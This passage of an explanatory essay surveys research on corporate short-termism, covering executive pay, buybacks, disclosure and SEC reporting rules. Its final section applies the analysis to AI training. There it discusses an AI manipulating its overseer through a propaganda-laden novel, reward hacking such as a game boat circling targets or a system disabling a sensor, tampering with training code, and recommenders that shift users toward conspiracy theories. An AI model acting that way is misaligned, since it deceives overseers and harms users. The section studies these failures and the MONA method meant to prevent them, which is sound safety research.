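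Investors can also be willing to pay for the distant future and still misjudge it. Kaplan counts the high prices of internet companies in the late 1990s as evidence that investors look far ahead, but many of those companies never produced the expected cash. Evidence cited by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen suggests that investors may make the opposite mistake with research inside established companies and undervalue it. If so, the shares of companies that do a lot of research should earn unusually high returns later, as the results arrive. But high returns could also be a reward for extra risk, so they would not prove that investors had undervalued the research.

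### Buybacks and acquisitions around vesting dates

If investors see through an executive's attempt to raise the share price, the shares should earn normal returns afterwards. Long-run returns after a cut in research are hard to interpret, because many other decisions affect the price in the meantime. Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022) therefore studied companies' buybacks of their own shares and acquisitions of other companies instead.

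A buyback is easier to judge because the company has bought its own shares, so their later return is the return on that purchase. If the shares do badly, the company paid too much, whatever caused the fall. An acquisition is often the largest decision a company makes, so it should account for a good part of the later movement in its share price.

The study uses scheduled vesting to measure short-term incentives, as the earlier vesting study did, and covers about 93,000 company-quarters from 2006 onwards. In a 2019 draft, 37.5% of companies bought back shares in an average quarter, and 15.8% announced an acquisition. One standard deviation more vesting equity raised the first figure by 1.2 percentage points and the second by 0.6. It also went with these differences in share returns, measured against the market:

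| | After buybacks | After acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Two quarters around the event (yearly rate) | +0.61% | +1.47% |
| First year afterwards | −1.11% | −0.79% |
| Second year | −0.75% | −0.37% (not significant) |
| Third year | not significant | −0.73% |
| Fourth year | not significant | −0.62% |

Chief executives also tended to sell their own shares soon after announcing a buyback. Companies often justify buybacks by saying that their shares are cheap, and an executive who believed this would have reason to wait before selling. Companies that made acquisitions were more likely to write down the value of what they had bought if their chief executives had more equity vesting, which suggests that some had overpaid.

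One of the study's examples is the software company Bazaarvoice, which bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Its share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Justice Department sued to undo the deal on competition grounds, and the share price later fell below $7. Executives had written internally that the purpose was to eliminate their main competitor, so they probably knew a lawsuit was likely. None of the analysts' reports after the announcement mentioned that risk.

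In Stein's model, investors know what managers stand to gain and correct for it. The returns in the table suggest that investors did not here. One plausible reason, given by Edmans, Fang and Huang, is that vesting schedules are hard to reconstruct. Some of the information appears only when a company files its annual proxy statement, some is in footnotes to other filings, and turning it into a quarterly schedule requires an algorithm. Most public attention goes to how much executives earn rather than when they can sell their shares.

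The losses are smaller than they may appear. The average company in the sample was worth about $5 billion, and companies that repurchased shares bought back just under 1% of them in a quarter, or about $48 million worth. If the shares then return 1.9% less over two years, the remaining owners are about $0.9 million worse off than if the company had bought at a fair price. That loss is mostly a transfer to the shareholders who sold, who may include the chief executive. There is a net loss only if the company gave up good projects to fund the buyback, and controlling for investment hardly changed the link between vesting and buybacks. An earlier study by Almeida, Fos and Kronlund found that companies that bought back shares to meet earnings forecasts cut jobs and investment, but found no fall in shareholder value.

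The figures for acquisitions could mean a much larger loss. After subtracting the initial gain, they add up to about 1.8% of the company's value, or $90 million for a company worth $5 billion. But this assumes the acquisition caused the whole difference. If the acquirer's shares were already overpriced, part of the later fall would have happened anyway. A high share price also makes vesting equity worth more, so the executives with the most equity vesting may tend to be those whose shares are about to fall. For buybacks, the results held when the researchers controlled for recent returns and the company's valuation, which makes this explanation less likely there.

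In June 2026 Aghamolla and colleagues, who include Fang, described the losses in this study as economically modest. They also wrote that large-scale, well-identified evidence of large reductions in long-run value is still limited. They found that some companies do well after cutting research, which is one reason to be cautious about treating every cut as a loss.

### Listed and private companies

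Another way to look for lost value is to compare companies that have a share price with companies that don't. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) did this in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, using data on private American companies that cover more than 400,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011. They assume private companies face less short-term pressure. The owners often run the company themselves, and when they don't, they usually hold large stakes that are hard to sell, so they have good reason to watch its long-run value.

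Private companies invested substantially more than listed companies of similar size in the same industry with similar investment opportunities. This is surprising because a listing gives a company access to cheaper capital. When their opportunities changed, private companies also changed their investment about four times as much as listed companies did.

The main weakness is that private companies may not be a good standard for how much a listed company should invest, because owners choose whether to list, and those who do may have different projects or plans. Asker and colleagues therefore also compared companies before and after a change in listing. In another test, they used differences in the supply of start-up funding between states and years, which affect whether a company lists but should not affect its opportunities. The results held in both tests. Even so, managers of listed companies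 might respond slowly because they prefer a quiet life rather than because they worry about the share price.

To separate these explanations, Asker and colleagues measured how strongly share prices react to earnings news. Listed and private companies responded equally to new opportunities where prices did not react. Where prices reacted more, listed companies responded less, but private companies' response did not change. Stein's model would produce this pattern, because managers gain more from inflating earnings when prices react more strongly to them. A preference for a quiet life would not produce it.

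But companies that leave the stock market do not always invest more. In 1989, Kaplan published a study of buyouts in which investment firms took companies private. He found that capital spending fell significantly, while operating margins, cash flow and value rose compared with other companies in the same industry. Jensen's supporters would say that the new owners had stopped managers wasting money.

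But some of the higher margins could come from cuts in hidden investment, and Stein warned that outsiders may mistake such cuts for efficiency. Buyouts also leave a company with heavy debts and little spare cash, so its managers may face more short-term pressure than before, even without a share price. The contrast with the results of Asker and colleagues may therefore reflect differences in debt and ownership among private companies. Neither comparison shows how much value listed companies lost by investing too little, since neither measures what the missing investment would have earned.

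### Earnings targets and growth

Even a well-measured loss at some companies does not show how much the whole economy loses. Roe's *Stock Market Short-Termism* (2022) reviewed the studies of individual companies, found no consensus among them, and argued that their results would often not hold for the whole economy. If one company neglects a profitable project, a competitor or a start-up can take it, so the economy may lose much less than the company does.

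In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Terry (2023) tries to estimate how earnings targets affect the whole economy by building them into a model of economic growth. Terry starts with data on about 1,500 listed American companies from 1990 to 2018, which did about half of the country's corporate research by the end of the period. At a typical company in the sample, research spending equals about 60% of profit, so cutting it by a tenth would raise profit by about 6%, ignoring tax.

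At companies that just met analysts' forecasts, research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly than at companies that just missed them, and growth in new patents over the next four years was 23% lower. General expenses, which include advertising and much hidden investment, also grew 3.5 points more slowly, while the difference in capital spending was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Accounting rules may explain this contrast, because capital spending lowers profit only gradually.

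Top executives whose companies just met the target earned 3.6% more than those whose companies just missed it. They were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year, when the average departure rate was 12.3%. Their companies' shares did better around the announcement. Terry suggests that sounder companies can cut research with less harm, so more of them end up just above the target. Investors may therefore be right to prefer companies that just meet it, and the cuts need not have fooled them.

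Terry stresses that these comparisons are a sign that companies manage their results, not evidence of what meeting a target causes. They also help to estimate a model in which managers like research more than the owners do, for example because it enlarges the business they run. In the model, boards respond by penalizing managers who miss the forecast. This benefits the owners but may hurt other people.

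Suppose a research project costs 100 and brings the company 95. The manager wants it for prestige but cancels it under pressure to meet the forecast, which saves the owners 5. But if competitors and customers would have gained 20 from the discoveries, the cancellation costs society 15. Rival companies cannot easily make up for this loss, because they too would consider only their own share of the gains.

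Terry estimates that short-term pressure raises the average company's value by about 1% but lowers economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, for example from 2.05% to 2.00%. This reduces welfare by as much as a permanent cut in consumption of about 1%, which is close to some estimates of the welfare loss from inflation. An earlier draft of *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry 2017) put the loss of growth at 0.1 percentage points a year, so the figure is sensitive to how the model is built.

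The gain to owners depends even more on the model's assumptions. Boards in Terry's model choose the pressure that maximizes company value, so pressure can hardly be bad for owners. In Stein's model the pressure comes from the stock market, no board can remove it, and owners lose. Terry accepts that some pressure probably arises in this way. The size of the jump at analysts' forecasts does not show how much of it does, because in Terry's model the jump also grows when managers know more than outsiders and can more easily avoid missing the target.

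### What should have happened by now

Kaplan asks why the damage has not appeared if American companies have neglected the future for so long. In 1980 Hayes and Abernathy wrote that devotion to short-term returns had led many American companies to give up long-term technological superiority. Michael Porter made a similar argument in 1992. Enough time has since passed for the damage they feared to show, but in 2017 corporate profits were close to their highest share of national income since 1951.

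High profits are good evidence against a general collapse, but they would not rule out a moderate loss. In the earlier example of Stein's model, the company reports about 483 a year when it could report 500, a permanent shortfall of just over 3%. Much larger changes, including globalization and information technology, affected profits over the same period. Profits can also rise because companies face less competition, and Kaplan accepts that the largest technology companies now have some market power.

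Kaplan also looks at investors who could profit from others' short-sightedness. Venture capital funds, which finance young companies, usually have about ten years to invest and return the money. If listed companies leave many good long-term projects undone, these funds should earn unusually high returns and attract much more capital. He divides the cash a fund paid its investors by the cash they put in, discounting both at the S&P 500's return. A result of 1.2 means investors ended up with 20% more than they would have had in the index.

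Funds started between 1988 and 1998 mostly scored well above 1.3. Those from 1999 to 2002 scored well below 1, those from 2003 to 2008 slightly above it, and those from 2009 to 2013 about 1.2. Investors committed roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of the stock market's value to such funds each year, except during the internet boom and a slump in the early 1990s. Kaplan sees no sign of a large and lasting opportunity.

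This test covers only projects that an outsider can take over. A start-up can develop a drug that a large company has ignored, but it cannot improve that company's customer service or train its staff. Kaplan also finds that the best returns are concentrated in a few funds and probably depend on scarce skill. A shortage of that skill could therefore keep venture capital small even if listed companies were neglecting good projects.

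Kaplan assesses valuations with the relation P/E = 1/(R − g), where P/E is the price divided by yearly earnings, R is the discount rate and g is the expected rate of growth. If companies were underinvesting in their future, both g and P/E should be low. In 2017 the ratio based on ten years of average earnings was 28.7, compared with a historical median of 16.1. This implies that R − g had fallen from 6.2% to 3.5%.

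But a fall in R has the same effect as a rise in g. Kaplan cites evidence that real interest rates had fallen by perhaps 3 percentage points since the early 1980s, a fall that could account for the whole change. He replies that very low real rates have usually coincided with lower valuations. The ratio therefore gives no evidence that growth expectations fell, but it cannot show that they were as high as they should have been.

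Roe (2022), in *Looking for the Economy-Wide Effects of Stock Market Short-Termism*, tests three of the critics' predictions: that research is falling, that buybacks are draining companies of cash, and that investment is falling faster in America than in Europe and Japan, where stock markets have less influence. Corporate research has in fact grown faster than the American economy since the 1970s. Companies' cash holdings reached near-record levels while buybacks rose, because companies borrowed about as much as they paid out. Capital spending did fall in America, but it fell faster in Europe and Japan.

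The alarming figures for buybacks also leave out the money companies raise from investors. Critics often cite a finding that S&P 500 companies paid out more than 90% of their profits in dividends and buybacks. Kaplan reports that the figure fell to about 44% when Fried and Wang subtracted the money companies raised by issuing shares. For all listed companies it was 33%, or 22% after subtracting new borrowing as well. Shareholders can also invest the money they receive in other companies.

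Some long-term spending should end, and investor pressure may help end it. When the Wausau Paper Company closed a mill in Wisconsin, senators from both parties blamed short-sighted hedge funds and proposed a law to restrain them. Roe argues in his book that the company had been too slow to accept that people were using less paper. The workers' losses were real, but a longer horizon would not have restored demand for paper.

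Roe concedes that investment and research might have grown even more without short-term pressure. He argues that governments should have better evidence of a severe problem before they adopt expensive reforms, and that cuts in public research funding may be a more obvious problem to address first. This is a reasonable standard for policy, but a substantial loss could exist without meeting it. If growth had been lower by Terry's 0.05 percentage points in each of the 35 years after Hayes and Abernathy wrote, American output would have been about 1.7% smaller by the end. That loss would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, yet it would not be noticeable in the trends that Kaplan and Roe examine.

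## Do later pay dates and better disclosure solve the problem?

If executives neglect the future because they can sell their shares soon, boards can make them wait longer. Boards can also reclaim pay that depended on false accounts, and regulators can change what companies report and how often. All these remedies have drawbacks, and economists have found conditions in which some of them make short-termism worse.

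### Pay that stays at risk after the job ends

Under an ordinary award, an executive who stays until the vesting date can sell and leave before the damage from a cut appears. *Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2012) looks for the best contract when a chief executive can do this, can also save privately, and must be given a reason to work hard. The solution is an account that the company opens when it appoints the chief executive. It holds the present value of all the executive's future pay, partly in company shares and partly in cash. The executive can withdraw only a set percentage each year, and the account stays open after they leave.

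The company keeps adjusting the mix of shares and cash in the chief executive's account. In the paper's example, a chief executive on $10 million can give up a week's holiday for a project that would raise the company's value by 10%. The holiday is worth 6% of pay, or $600,000, so the executive needs $6 million in shares to make the work worthwhile. If the share price halves, the shares are worth $3 million and total pay is $7 million. The holiday is now worth $420,000, but the project would add only $300,000 to the shares. The company therefore uses $1.2 million of the account's cash to buy more shares. The executive pays for these shares, so the adjustment doesn't reward failure the way lowering the exercise price of options after a fall does.

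The account deters short-termism by making the executive withdraw money slowly. Suppose the same executive starts with $6 million in shares and $4 million in cash, and secretly drops good projects. The share price rises by 10%, then falls to 2% below its starting point when investors find out. The account grows to $10.6 million, a few shares are sold to restore the original mix, and the account then shrinks to $9.91 million. An executive who could empty it at the peak would gain $600,000, but one who could withdraw nothing until after the fall would lose about $94,000. With these numbers, dropping the projects pays only if the executive can withdraw more than about 13.5% of the account before investors find out.

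The account must stay partly in shares after retirement only because executives can harm later results. Pay must also become more sensitive to the share price over time, because an impatient executive gives less weight to a loss next year than to an equal gain today. This exposes the executive to more risk, so the company has to pay more.

Actual pay plans are much shorter. FCLTGlobal's *The Risk of Rewards* reports an average duration of 1.7 years for chief executives' pay plans at companies in a worldwide share index. FCLTGlobal, which promotes long-term investing, also concludes that the case for performance pay's long-term effects rests on theory rather than evidence.

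Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal (2017) provide some of the missing evidence by studying votes on shareholder proposals to link executives' pay to long-term results. A company where such a proposal wins 51% of the vote should be much like one where it wins 49%, so a close result assigns long-term pay almost at random. Companies where the proposal narrowly passed later had higher market value and better operating performance than those where it narrowly failed. They also invested more in innovation and in relations with groups such as employees and customers.

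The higher market value alone would show only that investors expected longer-dated pay to help, but the operating results are stronger evidence that it did. The method measures the effect only at companies where shareholders were evenly divided, and it cannot show how long executives should wait for their pay. Shareholder votes of this kind may also become rarer. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to abolish the federal rule that lets shareholders put proposals on a company's ballot, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

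### What the wait costs

A later share price reflects more of an old decision's results, but also more unrelated events. If a share's yearly returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 30%, the standard deviation is about 67% over five years and 95% over ten. The effect of a decision that added 5% to the company's value soon becomes hard to distinguish from the effects of interest rate changes, competitors' moves and later managers' work.

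The best pay date therefore depends on when investors can learn the result. If the results of a drug trial will be published in year four, paying the executive on the year-four price makes sense, and waiting until year twelve would mostly add noise. Scoring an AI system only after outcomes are known would raise a similar question of timing.

Executives also want to spend their money and spread their risks. Those who cannot sell their shares may demand higher pay or refuse risky projects that the owners would like. In some models, companies therefore let shares vest early and accept some short-termism. The account avoids part of this trade-off because it can sell shares after a price rise and keep the proceeds in case the price falls back, though the executive still cannot spend them.

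*Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) shows that a long vesting period can even cause short-termism if the board may dismiss the executive in the meantime. Suppose an executive has shares worth $10 million that vest in year five, and the board will decide in year two whether to keep them in the job. They have an 80% chance of staying. Cutting investment would raise this to 90% but make the shares worth 3% less. If dismissal means losing the shares, the cut raises the shares' expected value to the executive from $8 million to $8.73 million. If the executive would keep the shares even after dismissal, the cut would instead lower that value by $300,000.

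Letting dismissed executives keep their shares would remove this incentive, but it would also reward some who had done little work. In Laux's model, the best vesting schedule balances the incentive to work against the incentive to invest for the long term, and some short-termism may remain.

A company may also find it hard to keep its promise to pay late. Once the executive has done the work, both sides can gain by agreeing to an early payment, because the executive wants the money and no longer needs an incentive. An executive who foresees this has less reason to care about the long term from the start. If the owners suspect that current results are inflated, they will hesitate to settle early, which helps to keep the original contract in place. *Liquidity and Manipulation of Executive Compensation Schemes* (2008) concludes that making manipulation harder can therefore leave a company worse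 off.

Forcing companies to pay later has uncertain effects too. *Regulating deferred incentive pay* considers proposals to make banks delay bonuses. In its model, an employee brings in business, which the employer can see at once, and checks its quality, which becomes clear only over time. A loan officer, for example, finds borrowers and judges whether they will repay. Compulsory delay can increase or reduce this checking, depending on how important it is to bring in business. The employer still decides how much to pay, and may offer weaker incentives when delay makes them more expensive.

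### The last years in office

*CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* (Marinovic and Varas, 2019) studies the best contract for a manager who can inflate a performance measure in ways that harm the company. The contract defers pay, but its incentives vest at an increasing rate, and pay becomes very sensitive to short-term performance. Managers then manipulate the measure more in their final years, as the owners expected when they designed the contract.

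Discouraging manipulation can cost the owners more in a manager's last year than in earlier ones. In year three, the owners already need the manager to hold shares in years four, five and six, as a reason to work hard in those years. The same shares discourage manipulation in year three, because its costs will lower their value. In the final year, only shares held after retirement can discourage manipulation. Those shares can't motivate further work, and the owners must compensate the manager for the risk of holding them, so it can be cheaper to tolerate some manipulation.

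The account designed by Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues prevents all short-termism, including in the last year, and the company pays whatever this costs. In Marinovic and Varas's model, the owners decide how much manipulation is worth preventing, so a burst of manipulation before retirement doesn't prove that the board chose the wrong contract. But it may be a reason for directors to examine a departing executive's last decisions more closely.

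### Taking pay back

A clawback lets a company take back pay. A rule the SEC adopted in 2022 has required listed companies to have a clawback policy since late 2023. If a company has to correct a material error in its accounts, it must recover the excess pay its current and former executive officers received in the three previous financial years, whether or not they were at fault. If an executive received a $1 million bonus but would have received $600,000 based on the correct figures, the company must recover $400,000.

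The rule covers pay that depends on accounting results, the share price or total shareholder return, but not salary, or shares and options that vest with time alone. Under this rule, an executive who sells $5 million of such shares at a price that false accounts have raised by 10% can keep the extra $455,000. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers profits from share sales, but only those of the chief executive and chief financial officer, and only when misconduct led to the correction of the accounts.

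A company that cuts advertising or research does not have to correct its accounts, because they truthfully record the lower spending. The rule therefore misses the kind of short-termism that Stein describes. It could also encourage such cuts, since companies moved from accounting adjustments to real cuts when Sarbanes-Oxley tightened accounting rules.

Even for false accounts, recovering only the excess is a weak deterrent. If a company has a one in three chance of being caught, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for an earlier period, the executive in the example would keep, on average, two thirds of the $400,000. An executive who is caught still keeps the pay they would have received for honest figures, so a stronger deterrent has to come from dismissal, fines, lawsuits or prison.

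Withholding money is easier than recovering it. Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues prefer gradual vesting for this reason, and because the account works without a further decision by the board. The two remedies can also support each other. *Clawback Provisions, Executive Pay, and Accounting Manipulation* (Remesal, 2018) argues that when clawbacks are difficult to enforce, adopting one can make it best to shift pay towards the long term.

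### More precise profits, less investment

Under Stein's assumptions, the problem would disappear if investors could see and value everything a company spends on its future. *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2016) shows why improving disclosure does not always help. It distinguishes hard information, which a company can report as a figure that others can check, from soft information, which nobody can check in this way. Profit is hard information, while the skills of the staff and the loyalty of customers are mostly soft.

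In a simple example, half of all companies are strong and half are weak, but investors cannot tell them apart. A weak company is worth 100 and always has low profit. Without staff training, a strong company is worth 200 and has high profit. If it trains its staff, it will be worth 220, but the cost gives it a 50% chance of low profit this year. Investors cannot see whether it trains them. Managers care equally about the current price and the company's eventual value.

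If companies publish no profit figures, the price is the same whatever a manager does, so every strong company trains its staff. If companies always publish exact figures, a low profit makes a strong company look weak. Suppose investors expect strong companies to train. They will then pay 220 for a company with high profit and 140 for one with low profit, since a third of the latter are strong. Training lowers a strong company's expected price by 40 and raises its eventual value by only 20, so the manager drops it. Investors come to expect this, and the results are:

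| Chance that the accounts reveal this year's profit | Do strong companies train staff? | Average gap between price and true value | Average company value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | 60 | 160 |
| 30% | Yes | 54 | 160 |
| 100% | No | 0 | 150 |

With exact accounts, investors value every company correctly, but the average company is worth 10 less. In this example, managers make better decisions when prices contain no information than when they contain partial information. If investors could see each company's eventual value, they would again price every company correctly, and strong companies would train their staff. But investors can't see it, because the benefits of training come later.

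Publishing less, however, makes it more expensive for a company to raise money. An investor who suddenly needs cash may have to sell to someone who knows more, such as a hedge fund. Investors who foresee this demand a larger stake for their money. Precise accounts reduce the seller's disadvantage, so investors accept a smaller stake.

The best disclosure policy therefore depends on the company's investment opportunities. If it has few good investments, precise accounts do little harm. If its investments are very good, managers will make them anyway, as they would in the example if training added more than 50. Vague accounts are most useful when the opportunities fall between these extremes.

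A company may want to stay vague about its profit but be unable to. If it invests and still has a good year, the manager will want to publish the exact profit. Investors will then take silence as a sign of a bad year, and managers will cut investment to avoid having one. A legal limit on disclosure could solve this problem, at least in the model, but a single limit would suit few companies. In *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, an earlier version of the paper, Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013) also point out that a government may care more about protecting small investors, which calls for more disclosure.

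Some companies have refused to publish figures on these grounds. When Google first sold shares to the public, it said it would not forecast its earnings because forecasts would encourage short-termism. Porsche lost its place in a German share index in 2001 because it would not report quarterly. The managers either believed the argument or found it convenient, since less disclosure also protects them from scrutiny.

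### Would fewer reports help?

American companies moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports at different times between the 1950s and 1970. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) compared companies that had started reporting more often with companies that had not, and found that investment fell considerably in the first group. They concluded that short-termism explained the fall better than an end to wasteful spending.

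Studies of later periods offer some support. Ernstberger, Link and Vogler found more short-termism in European Union countries with quarterly reports than in those with half-yearly ones, and Cheng, Subrahmanyam and Zhang found that companies issuing quarterly earnings forecasts spend less on research (both cited in Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2013). The second result may reflect the kind of company that chooses to issue forecasts.

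Evidence from Britain suggests otherwise. Britain required quarterly statements from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found no material effect on investment, and most companies continued to report quarterly after they were free to stop. However, the British rules allowed a company to describe its business in words without giving profit figures, so they are a poor test of whether reporting precise quarterly profits leads companies to cut investment.

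American companies now file three quarterly reports and an annual one. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting them replace the quarterly reports with a single report on the first six months of the year. Under the *Proposal to Allow Optional Semiannual Reporting*, an auditor would review the new report but not fully audit it, and it would contain the same kinds of information as a quarterly one.

By 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the proposal, according to a count by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. People who write to a regulator are not a representative sample, but some specialists object too. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), a group of Wharton professors argue that the SEC overstates the benefits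 and understates the harms. The plan was still a proposal in late November, and A&O Shearman expected final rules in early 2027.

Letting companies stop quarterly reporting might change little at first. Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026) summarises an October conference where speakers expected that large companies could face objections from analysts and might keep publishing quarterly figures. Lenders, and banks that sell new securities, may also want these figures. The companies under the most pressure from investors may therefore find it hardest to stop publishing them.

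Companies that stopped quarterly reporting would announce profits every six months instead of every three. This might save a project whose costs fall in one quarter and whose benefits arrive in the next. It would do much less for a project that takes ten years. Investors would also wait longer for news, so an executive who sold shares in the meantime could know more than the buyers.

### The use of early results

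All these remedies try to make executives care less about the near term. But owners also need early results so they can stop bad projects. Suppose a project costs 60 now and 60 next year, and has an even chance of returning 200 or nothing. Its expected loss, ignoring interest, is 20. If a test after the first year shows whether the project will succeed, the company can skip the second payment when the result is bad, which turns the expected loss into an expected gain of 10.

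Early results also help a board to judge its chief executive. Suppose half of all candidates are able and add 30 a year to the company's value, and the rest are weak and reduce it by 20 a year. If the board can't judge a new chief executive until five years have passed, the appointment adds 25 on average over those years. If it can judge after one year and replaces a weak chief executive with another candidate from the same pool, the five-year average rises to 75. The company could therefore choose projects with earlier results, even if they were worth up to 50 less, and be no worse off.

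Some investment in quick projects can therefore be part of a good contract, as Laux also argues. In Terry's model, near-term pressure can also restrain spending when managers want larger research budgets than the owners do. And the vesting schedule that best protects long-term investment may give a chief executive too little reason to work hard this year.

The argument depends on the early results being hard to fake. In the example, a weak chief executive who could look able for a year by cutting staff training would keep the job, and the company would also lose the training. Drug trial results and contract renewals are harder to fake in this way than a quarter's profit.

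## Where do AI systems get a present score that stands for the future?

A developer who trains an AI system for long tasks has much the same problem as a board that must pay its chief executive before a ten-year project has finished. The results of an action may take months to appear, but the developer needs a score for it now. That score can be an overseer's forecast or the output of a statistical model trained on earlier results. It also matters whether the training procedure reinforces each action by its own score alone or adds up the scores over a whole task.

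### An overseer who forecasts

In the simplest arrangement, training is myopic, and an overseer scores each action immediately by its expected long-term usefulness. In the earlier example, spending 100 to receive 250 ten years later scored 15.8.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that the system would still take year ten into account, even though it never receives a reward from that year. To earn the 15.8 reliably, it has to tell good investments from bad ones, and the obvious way to do that is to work out what each will return. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the same reasoning. Myopic training limits which scores reinforce an action, but not how far ahead the system plans when it chooses one.

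Ngo also pointed out that any set of such scores corresponds to a set of ordinary rewards. If M(s, a) is the overseer's score for action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows, ordinary reinforcement learning will favour the same actions when the reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

The last term is the highest score available in the next situation, discounted by one step. One year after the investment, the 250 still to come is worth 250/1.08⁹, or 125.1, which discounted by another year is 115.8. The reward for investing is 15.8 − 115.8, or −100, which is the cost of the project. The same formula gives zero for each year of waiting and 250 for the final year. The overseer's forecast and the plain cash flows create the same incentive, as long as the system cannot interfere with the scoring.

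A score given in the present can train an AI system to pursue a distant aim. Suppose a system adds one feature to a company's software in each training episode, and a human judge scores the feature by guessing how many users it will attract. A system that learns to simulate the launch and count the new users will predict the judge's scores well, so training reinforces this way of choosing features. The system ends up selecting for the company's long-term growth, although it receives no reward after the episode ends.

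Forecasting is also hard for the overseer. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could learn from a simple reward for winning. Ngo estimated that its development would have taken years or decades longer if people had first needed to understand the merits of each move. An overseer can judge a speech better after hearing the audience's reaction than from the draft.

Ngo also did not think that myopic training would stop a system from manipulating its overseer. He imagined a system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to forecast the rest of the book. A forecast detailed enough to reproduce the propaganda may persuade the overseer, who then gives the first paragraph a higher score. A vaguer forecast would avoid this, but an overseer probably couldn't use one to supervise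 the building of a rocket, where the choice of nuts and bolts matters months later.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, agreed that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking, but defended such training for a different reason. He argued that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan score highest, while a small error in an overseer's approval of single actions is unlikely to do so. One of his examples was a racing game in which a boat earned points for hitting targets along the course. The boat learned to circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. A person approving each move would have rejected the circling.

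Suppose ordinary work earns 1 point a step, and a fault in the scoring gives 5 points a step in a strange situation twenty steps away. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a system to give up twenty steps of work to get there, because it then gains 4 extra points at every step. With myopic training, the fault affects only the last move into that situation, unless the overseer's forecasts also include the faulty points. Ngo agreed that the two methods differ in this way when a system tampers with its own training code, though he thought a system would rarely discover such tampering by accident. He expected manipulation to work differently, because the overseer's forecasts would carry the error back to earlier actions.

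They disagreed mainly about whether people can judge an action without predicting its results. Shah thought they often can, since most people reject some actions without calculating anything. He also expected that AI assistance could keep the overseer more capable than the system in training. He agreed that if a system were more capable than its overseer, approval would probably have to focus on consequences.

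### A recommender that learns from whole sessions

The forecaster can also be a statistical model. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, discuss recommenders that choose content by a predicted long-term measure, such as the time a user will spend watching in a session, which YouTube used in 2016. One part of such a recommender predicts the measure for each video it could show next. The other part shows the video with the highest prediction, without planning which videos to show after it.

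The company then collects data on what users did, trains the predictor further and deploys the recommender again. Repeating this cycle can produce plans that exist only across a series of choices.

Suppose a session can begin with a funny clip or with the first episode of a documentary series. The original recommender usually follows the first episode with something unrelated, and the user soon leaves. The predictor learns from these sessions that starting with the clip leads to 15 minutes of watching and starting with the first episode to only 10. It also learns that after the first episode, the second would keep the user for another 40 minutes. The retrained recommender therefore still opens with the clip, but whenever a session does begin with the first episode, it follows with the second:

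| Average minutes watched when the session begins with | The clip | The first episode |
|---|---|---|
| Original recommender | 15 | 10 |
| After one round of retraining | 15 | 45 |

In the next round, the predictor learns the new averages, and the recommender starts opening with the first episode. Training has led it to choose a slow start that makes the session longer, although it still only picks the video with the highest number.

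Each round estimates the long-run results of the current way of choosing, then uses those estimates to choose better. This is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the recommender will eventually choose as full reinforcement learning would, if its predictions become accurate enough. They suggest measuring its horizon by the longest-term metric it predicts rather than by the single choice it makes. A recommender that predicts whether users will still subscribe in a year may therefore learn to plan a year ahead.

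The accuracy condition is hard to meet. In the example, the company will see the 45 minutes only if some sessions still begin with the first episode while the recommender prefers the clip. Users' tastes and the supply of videos also change between rounds, and companies filter and reorder recommendations to add variety. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect. Their result describes an idealised loop, and they did not measure it in any real recommender.

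A longer horizon is not always better for users. A misleading headline gains a click now and loses trust later, so a recommender that predicts only the next click will favour it, while one that predicts longer use may not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also reward a recommender for changing what users like. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a user dislikes conspiracy theories so much that showing him the first one scores -100. It also turns him into a believer, who rates each later one at 100. The recommender's total is -100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so showing him conspiracy theories yields a net gain only over a horizon of three or more steps.

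The recommender can learn a plan even if nobody at the company understands why the plan works. Ngo's overseer could reward only plans whose benefits the overseer could foresee, but retraining on results also reinforces plans whose benefits nobody foresaw.

### Approval that ignores the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that deliberately gives up such unforeseen plans. They work at Google DeepMind, and Shah is the paper's senior author. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

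r(MONA) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action helps later. For the ten-year project, rᴵ would be −100 and rᴬ would be 115.8. The overseer may spend a long time on the estimate, or even commission research, but must not base it on what happened after the action.

MONA targets reward hacking that takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the fact that it no longer works. Farquhar and colleagues analyse it in terms of control incentives. A system has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it. This requires a chain of cause and effect that runs from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next situation, which affects the one after it, and every later reward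 counts, so the system has an incentive to control all later situations and rewards. In MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count, so the theorem implies that the system has no incentive to control anything beyond the current step.

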